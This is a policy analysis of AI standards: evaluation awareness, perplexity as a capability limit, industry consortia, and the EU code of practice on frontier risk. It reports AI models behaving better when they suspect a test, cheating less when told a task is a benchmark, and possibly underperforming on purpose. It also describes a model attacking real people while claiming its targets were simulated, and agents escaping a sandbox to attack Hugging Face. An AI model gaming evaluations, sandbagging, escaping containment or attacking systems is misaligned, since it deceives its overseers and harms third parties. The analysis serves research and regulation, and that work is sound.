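A precise, repeatable test will still give misleading results if the product behaves differently while being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and fully turn on their pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

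Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, run on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If such a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real uses and suspects 96 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 per cent of tests, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. But if a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the results are accurate. Evaluators can't tell from the 96 per cent figure which case applies.

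Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found, in 43 per cent of transcripts, signs inside the model that linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

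*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure an effect, in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single artificial task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the result shows that one sentence in a prompt can change a safety score by 27 percentage points.

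Models can also misjudge whether they are being tested. During a British cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

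Good behaviour in a test has therefore become weaker evidence of safety, though bad behaviour is still informative. This is a problem for standards because certification depends on good behaviour in tests. European regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal partly by measuring emissions on real roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check systems in use, and the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

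### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed publicly about perplexity, a measure that seems much simpler than a test of behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared metric for safety standards. OpenAI's leaders wanted AI companies to agree informally on limits that no company would cross until it could monitor its models well enough.

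A language model predicts text in small pieces called tokens by giving each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity.

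OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems.

The proposal is attractive partly because the quantity is well defined and a company can measure it the same way each time. Some American laws identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, which becomes a worse guide as training gets more efficient. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

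Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss misses the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do things such as solve science problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI models by their loss and by an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

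| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is based on, but those weaknesses would have to be very large to explain the wide gap in measured ability between GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss.

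Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on a similar index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent of the current rate. The effect could be smaller, because companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

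Comparing companies is harder still, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a short passage a total probability of 1 in 256, its perplexity is 4 when it reads the passage as four tokens but 2 when it reads it as eight. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but they can't correct for each company testing on its own private code. For that reason, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the trends in the two companies' losses, not their values.

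The measure is also easy to manipulate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A company could also manipulate the measure more subtly. Suppose its model has a loss of 0.76 and gives a probability of one half to a token that makes up one in every hundred. Cutting that probability to one in ten billion would raise the loss by 0.22 to 0.98, almost the level of GPT-3.5, and the company could reverse the change after the measurement. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice, but OpenAI's essays don't provide for one. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

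A limit also needs to be linked to harm, and nobody could state in advance how perplexity relates to harm. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's scale. Perplexity helps show that a company's models are improving quickly, but a limit based on it alone would miss about half of the limit's purpose.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but each is harder to define. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that its ability to evade monitoring is being tested.

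### Wait, or standardise now?

One conclusion from these studies is that committees should wait for better science, because a bad test in a harmonised standard could give companies an undeserved presumption of conformity for years. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

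The history of the insulation test supports the opposite conclusion. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks in 1858, when engineers had no agreed unit of resistance for comparing cables. A British committee began work on a unit in 1861 and issued standard coils in 1865. The unit was more than 1 per cent smaller than intended. Physicists could find and correct the error because they had a common unit to check their measurements against, and they would have had less to compare if they had waited for a perfect one.

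AI lacks a single quantity like resistance, so the parallel is a stronger argument for common procedures than for pass marks. NIST has taken roughly this approach. Its voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report a test, but not what score is good enough. The government network based its own document on this guidance.

The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Civil rights groups welcomed it in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) but wanted NIST to strengthen and expand it. Princeton researchers drew attention to the reliability of agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An average score can hide differences in reliability. One agent might complete the same 80 tasks out of 100 every day, while another fails at a different 20 each day. Both score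 80 per cent, but a hospital can plan for the failures of only the first.

NIST has also launched a programme to test models on data that their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training models on the answers. It also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in MMLU, so somebody independent needs to check the questions.

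Common reporting rules would help even where no good test exists. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Unless companies define "AI research" the same way, the public can track each company over time but can't compare companies.

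It seems better to standardise reports and procedures now and leave pass marks until the tests improve. Others can reanalyse the records produced under a flawed reporting rule, whereas a flawed pass mark can give a dangerous system legal protection. For the hiring tool, a standard could already require the developer to report error rates for women and men, the number of people tested and the margin of error. An authority could verify objectively that the developer had reported them, as the Commission's checklist requires, and use the figures to decide whether the gap between women's and men's error rates is acceptable.

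## Cases of industry consortia and informal standards

Companies can create de facto standards for tests and procedures without a formal committee or a vote by a national body. One company or a group of them publishes a specification, and others adopt it. The best-documented AI cases are company safety frameworks, the AILuminate benchmark, the C2PA format for recording where media come from, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools.

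### How a specification spreads without a committee

Free code is often the fastest way to spread a standard. A programmer who downloads working software can use a protocol the same day, whereas a formal standard usually costs money and leaves the programming to the buyer. TCP/IP spread partly through free code. Dominant firms can also spread a standard. If the largest phone makers attach a certain kind of record to every photograph, website operators have a reason to build sites that read it.

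Customers and insurers can also insist on a specification. In the 1890s American fire insurers supported the electrical testing laboratory that became UL, because bad wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. Insurance seems to have played little part in AI standards so far.

Companies also imitate each other. When one publishes a safety policy, journalists and governments ask its rivals for theirs. Imitation is an unreliable way to spread a safety standard, because a company can copy the headings of a rival's policy, leave out the expensive promises and still have a policy to show. A technical protocol is harder to copy partially, since a program that implements only half of it will probably fail to connect.

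### Company safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

A frontier safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By August 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies. In these policies, all three companies described the threats covered, said when they would test for them, and said they intended to explore outside oversight.

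At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR later counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty companies had none. Twelve is still a lot compared with the output of JTC 21, which took more than three years to finish one standard. Imitation may be only part of the explanation, since the Seoul commitments listed much of what a policy should contain.

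Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* requires members to prove that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and are committed to safety. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer some months behind the leaders could therefore qualify, but none of the six members was Chinese. These criteria exclude universities, non-profits and governments. The Forum is legally an American trade association and publishes non-binding issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biological and cyber risks.

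Companies can easily change their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Many revisions only clarified the text, but some weakened the commitments. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic released a model that needed stricter security, version 2.2 narrowed the security commitment so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause training whenever safeguards could not keep up. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

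The companies argue that if one developer held back alone, a less careful one would take the lead. That may be true, but it means that one company's promise is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when people most need it.

California has since made such frameworks compulsory through SB 53, and the EU's code of practice calls for similar ones. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but developers still write their own commitments.

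Outside scrutiny depends on invitations from the companies. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This revealed much more than anyone could learn from reading the company's policy. But METR relies on the companies it evaluates to give it free access to their models.

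### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the Forum's founders, now want something stronger than the Forum. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on such a body. The Trump administration had considered an independent regulator with industry input that summer (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026), but a draft executive order failed to win enough support. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

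The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can bar them from the business, and a federal agency must approve most of FINRA's rules. An authority without government backing would have none of this, and a member that disliked a rule could leave.

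The working group has also not settled whom the rules would cover. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the authority would write the criteria for when they are included. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, much as Stigler would have predicted.

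### MLCommons and AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, became known for tests of how fast computers run AI. In October 2023 it set up a working group on safety, which launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025) describes an open process, and MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* lists AI companies, academia and civil society among the participants. National standards bodies and regulators had no vote.

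MLCommons' safety benchmark sends a chatbot more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that other AI models then judge whether each response violates a set of guidelines. A chatbot is graded "good" if it produces between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system based on existing models. If the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, a chatbot can fail on 3 per cent and still be "good". Buyers can use these grades to compare products, but not to determine how many failures are acceptable.

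SC 42 moved more slowly on a similar subject. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), a 21-page report on whether graded benchmarking is feasible, appeared 19 months after AILuminate began issuing grades. The report covers AI systems of every kind, which is harder than covering only chatbots.

MLCommons wants to work alongside ISO, with ISO setting broad objectives and benchmark organisations turning them into numbers that they can update quickly. It is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark, and reports that two standards already cite its benchmarks as examples, which doesn't oblige anyone to use them. If this division of labour becomes common, though, a private consortium will choose the prompts and pass marks, and so decide much of what the standard requires in practice.

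The backers' financial interests are a further concern. In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Google and Microsoft sell chatbots that the programme could grade, and KPMG sells assurance. These interests don't prove that the grades are too generous, but an outside team could check by writing its own prompts for the same twelve categories and seeing whether the ranking holds. The paper by Ghosh and colleagues can't serve as that check because they helped to build the benchmark.

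### C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began in February 2021 and published its first full specification within a year. Cameras and editing programs that follow the specification attach a signed record of how a file was made and changed. Later tampering invalidates the signature.

The membership agreement, published by the Joint Development Foundation, names Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as the first steering committee. It sets out who can do what:

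| Level | Annual fee | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Steering member | $27,000 | Governs the project and joins any working group |
| General member | $5,000 | Joins any working group |
| Contributor | Nothing | Joins working groups that the steering committee chooses; no part in formal votes |

Members at the two paying levels also need a separate Linux Foundation membership. If the steering committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of three quarters of its active members. C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven committee members in November 2026, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, so if all are active, a decision needs nine votes and any three members can block it. The BBC is the only one that isn't a commercial company. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is a general member, so it can argue in the working groups but has no say on the steering committee. Members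 may not publicly disclose what happens in the project without approval, so outsiders can't follow the arguments any better than they can in JTC 21.

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of its format. The figure is the coalition's own, and it doesn't measure how many viewers look at the records.

C2PA has also gone furthest into ISO, with mixed results. JPEG Trust, which JPEG (2024) describes as built on C2PA, became an international standard in January 2025 (ISO/IEC, *JPEG Trust*, 2025). The coalition's own text entered ISO's fast track as ISO 22144. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no, mainly because the text cited outdated documents (*ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*). DIN's *Authenticity of Information* first listed the project as a draft international standard, but by July 2026 listed it as a committee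 draft, an earlier stage, without giving a reason. The fast track can evidently be slow even without a fight like the one over OOXML.

According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the European Commission is assessing an add-on to C2PA as one way for publishers to opt their work out of AI training.

The most useful criticism has come from people without power over the specification. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) recounts a hypothetical scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary maker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, enters her name when she installs it, and later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. The file's C2PA record could identify her. The scenario shows how a voluntary format can become hard to avoid when customers require it.

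The security researcher David Buchanan (2026) shows in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that a phone camera app with C2PA's highest security rating could be made to authenticate an AI-generated picture as a real photograph. He thinks nobody can realistically fix this on existing Android phones. The app had passed C2PA's product certification programme, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits with adding "trust and accountability".

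### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It gives AI applications a common way to reach outside data and tools, such as a calendar or a company database. Connecting five applications to 40 tools could otherwise require 200 separate connectors, while a shared protocol requires 45 implementations, one for each application and tool.

Anthropic published free code along with the specification, and GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's growth partly to its openness from the start. OpenAI, a direct competitor, adopted it in March 2025. In terms of the coordination game, Firm 2 accepted Firm 1's design after four months, without a committee. OpenAI had little reason to hold out, since it paid no royalties and had no popular protocol of its own to defend. ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux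 Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* reports that by the end of 2025 there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available.

The first version had no standard way to check whether a user was authorised to use a remote tool, and the maintainers added one four months later. A formal committee might have insisted on this security measure before publication, but it might also have taken much longer to publish.

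In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, where projects from Block and OpenAI joined it. Companies are more willing to build on a protocol that a competitor can't change at will. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid 350,000 dollars for influence over the foundation's direction, budget and choice of new projects. Each payment is almost as much as ETUC's annual grant for all its standards work. The money doesn't directly buy control of the protocol, because Anthropic says its maintainers still run it as before. The foundation later announced 97 new members, but the people whose emails and files the agents handle have no representation of their own.

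### Comparing the four

| | Safety frameworks | AILuminate | C2PA | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Three detailed policies in the first year | 14 months to version 1.0 | Under a year to version 1.0 | A major rival adopted it in four months |
| **Openness** | Policies public; each company decides alone | Broad working group | Free to join; steering members decide | Public code; maintainers decide |
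| **Enforceability** | Weak, except where law requires them | None; buyers may ask for a grade | Certification; some customers may insist | Incompatible products don't connect |
| **Independence** | Low; reviewers need the company's permission | Medium; AI companies help fund it | Low to medium; mostly large companies | Medium since the move to a foundation |

The ratings for independence are judgements and others might reasonably differ.

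All four were faster than the formal committees, but this comparison leaves out consortia that failed. A consortium that fails usually stops updating its website and leaves no minutes, so nobody knows how many groups tried to write an AI safety specification and gave up. JTC 21's delays, by contrast, are on record because a public authority set it a deadline. Even for the consortia that survived, adoption is a poor measure of benefit. NIST (2026) published a report on how researchers could evaluate the impact of AI standards, but nobody seems to have compared similar products with and without the specification in any of these four cases.

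### Capture or expertise?

Critics see such consortia as an open form of regulatory capture, in which companies no longer need to influence the regulator because they have replaced it. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to MCP, since developers and users both want tools to connect. It applies much more strongly to the safety frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions meet much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the companies themselves weakened the texts. To meet it fully, critics would also need a testable account of the public interest. The companies' early promises don't quite provide one, because a company can promise too much as well as too little.

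Outsiders also know enough to write the rules, although the companies claim otherwise. A non-profit came up with safety frameworks, a human rights group described the privacy risk in C2PA, and a lone researcher broke C2PA's best-rated camera app. The companies do have access to unreleased models, internal logs and the engineers who built the models. METR needed that access to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which is a better argument for making companies open their systems to qualified outsiders than for letting them write the rules alone.

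## Tests of standards against frontier risks

Frontier risks come from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's computers. A biased hiring tool can harm thousands of people, but it isn't expected to pose risks of this kind. Four texts on managing AI risk might apply to the developers of the most capable models: the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of these, only the EU chapter was written specifically for such developers.

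### What the texts ask of a developer

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, contains guidance and no requirements, so a company can't violate it. Its method comes from ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk. The company sets its objectives and decides how much risk it will take. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and chooses a response, which can be to reduce the risk, share it, accept it or give up the activity. The standard's annexes list objectives such as fairness and security, and sources of risk such as a high level of automation. A developer could discover through this method that its model might help someone make a weapon, but it could also use the method for years without considering that risk.

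NIST's framework lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. For example, someone should be responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and people who didn't build the system should help to assess it. The framework advises developers to stop if catastrophic risks are present, but leaves it to them to decide how much risk is tolerable. A 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific and lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

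JTC 21's draft standard, prEN 18228, is meant to turn Article 9 of the AI Act into requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's request did not cover general-purpose models, so the draft would affect a frontier model only when somebody builds it into a high-risk product such as a hiring tool.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory with a frontier model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company must test its model with about as much skill and effort as a likely attacker would use, and try to prevent the model from deliberately doing badly. Its testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

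The table's column for the JTC 21 draft shows what Article 9 and related articles of the Act require, because the draft has to follow them.

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework | JTC 21 draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named catastrophic hazards** | None | "Catastrophic risks" in general; weapons in the supplement | None | Four |
| **Capability tests** | No specific tests | General tests of safety and security | Tests that the product works as intended | State-of-the-art tests for dangerous abilities |
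| **Risk thresholds** | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides; remaining risk must be "acceptable" | Company sets measurable levels and a safety margin |
| **Duty to stop** | One option among several | Advice to stop | None stated, but an unacceptable risk breaks the law | No development, release or use unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
| **Security of model weights** | General security objective | Mentions theft of models; no set controls | Left to a separate draft on cybersecurity | Encryption, access limits, isolation and other controls |
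| **Outside review** | Not required | Outsiders or uninvolved staff | Not required for most products | Required, with exceptions |
| **Incident reports** | Internal records | Tell those affected; no deadline | Separate duty to tell an authority, normally within 15 days | Tell the authorities within 2 to 15 days |

The code is by far the most demanding of the four on frontier risk, but it still leaves the most important decision to the company, which is how much risk is acceptable. The company must define levels of risk in terms of what its model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. A careful company might set its next level at the ability to attack a well-defended network without help, while a careless one might set it much higher. The code's advantage is that the company must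 explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. The code's rules for protecting them are unusually precise. Companies must at least prepare for an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the attack. Each company decides whether to also prepare for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more. Companies don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

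### Appointed experts instead of a committee

Nine independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter. Hundreds of other participants commented on successive drafts, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for model providers. The chairs did not need the participants' consent, so they could keep a clause even if Google or a trade union objected to it. In a committee that needs consensus, sustained opposition would have been a reason to keep negotiating.

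This freedom allowed the code to require more than frontier developers already accept. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what those developers accept as the best available methods, and "state of the art" as work that goes beyond this, and they often require the state of the art. A committee of the same developers would find it easier to agree on best practice, because they already accept it.

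Appointed experts can also drop concerns that matter to people who weren't involved in the drafting. The code's first draft, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the final text includes it only as an example of a risk that companies should consider. Nobody elected the experts, and their authority comes mainly from the public bodies that later approved their work. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance.

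### Who signed it and who enforces it

By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were not listed. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act applies to any company that offers a frontier model in the EU. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

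The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The larger of the two amounts is the limit. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

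These are stronger powers than any standards committee has, but the Commission has used them cautiously. In late November it was still collecting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three non-profits published an open letter calling for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Why consensus might not work for catastrophic risk

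Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that a consensus committee could have written something like the code, or could write its successor.

A handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. They see their strongest models months before anyone else and own the test records. If a kettle maker exaggerates the difficulty of insulation, engineers at rival firms or universities can soon correct it. But when a frontier developer tells a committee that a test is impractical, its few rivals may be the only ones able to contradict it, and they may not want to run the test either.

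There is also little accident data on frontier AI risks, and nobody wants to wait for an AI-assisted pandemic to provide it. Boiler engineers could learn from many accidents. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1915.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, the highest accident rate consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*. If 50 frontier models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 3/50, or 6 per cent per model each year. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed long before then.

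Choosing a threshold is political too. A model might, for example, save 1,000 lives a year through medical research but add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, a tenth of the expected gain. Many people would still reject this trade-off, especially those who would bear the risk without sharing in the benefits. A committee's engineers can do the calculation, but they have no special authority to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

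Objectors can weaken a standard's text long before anyone votes on it, as participants in JTC 21 described. A company that expects to release several new models before the committee finishes may only need to delay the standard.

These arguments differ in strength. The shortage of accident data would be as much a problem for appointed experts and regulators as for a committee, and the code addresses it partly by adopting the precautionary principle, under which incomplete evidence is not a reason to ignore a risk. The concentration of knowledge is also a problem for regulators, although they, unlike a committee, can demand documents. The arguments about politics and dilution count specifically against consensus among interested parties.

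### What committees could agree on now

Supporters of consensus standards can reply that most of a safety regime doesn't depend on what level of risk is acceptable. Committees could agree on definitions, reporting formats, security controls and incident procedures now, and leave the risk thresholds to regulators.

Security controls are the easiest case. Much of the code's list would be familiar to any bank, such as multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption and a review every six months of who has access. Developers also want to protect their weights from competitors, so their interests largely coincide with the public's. The code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions.

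Incident reports need a common format because every jurisdiction will otherwise invent its own. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, which it defines differently. A committee could agree on one form even if governments keep their own deadlines.

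In its review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. But the review is also some evidence that people from rival countries can agree on principles. Its Chinese and Western contributors worked on a text that recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The text sets no thresholds itself, so it fits the proposed division of labour fairly well.

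Companies have less reason to cooperate on incident reports than on security, since a detailed account of a failure can help somebody sue them. To reduce this fear, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement doesn't bind American courts. The duty to report therefore has to come from law, even if a committee designs the form.

The proposed division also depends on governments setting the thresholds for frontier models. At present regulators don't, because the code lets each company propose its own. If committees standardised everything around the thresholds and governments never set them, companies would still make the decisions themselves, though they would document them well.

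### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents communicated there and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

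The incident involved loss of control and a cyberattack, two of the risks named in the code, though it was far from a catastrophe. It is a useful test of the code because OpenAI had signed it.

The consensus texts would have added little. Someone could have followed ISO/IEC 23894 by identifying the agents' autonomy as a source of risk and then choosing almost any response. NIST's framework calls for a way to switch off a misbehaving system, which would have been useful, but it doesn't specify how quickly the shutdown must work or who must monitor the system. JTC 21's draft would not have covered the evaluation, because OpenAI was testing the agents and not selling them as a high-risk product.

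It is less clear whether the AI Act covered the incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. The incident also happened shortly before the Commission could enforce these rules, though OpenAI's duties under them had started a year earlier for new models.

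If the code applied, several provisions mattered:

- OpenAI had to assess loss of control and cyberattacks, and to consider whether its models might collude. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk.
- It had to run lighter tests at set points during development, and could continue only if it judged the risk acceptable.
- It had to put safeguards in place that would hold up under pressure.
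- It had to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved.

No clause in the code expressly requires a developer to stop a model under test from attacking somebody else's computers, which is the rule OpenAI most needed. The code does call for "sandboxes around models", but as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. A company could infer the missing rule from the general duty to keep risks acceptable, and OpenAI should have, but a specific rule is harder to overlook.

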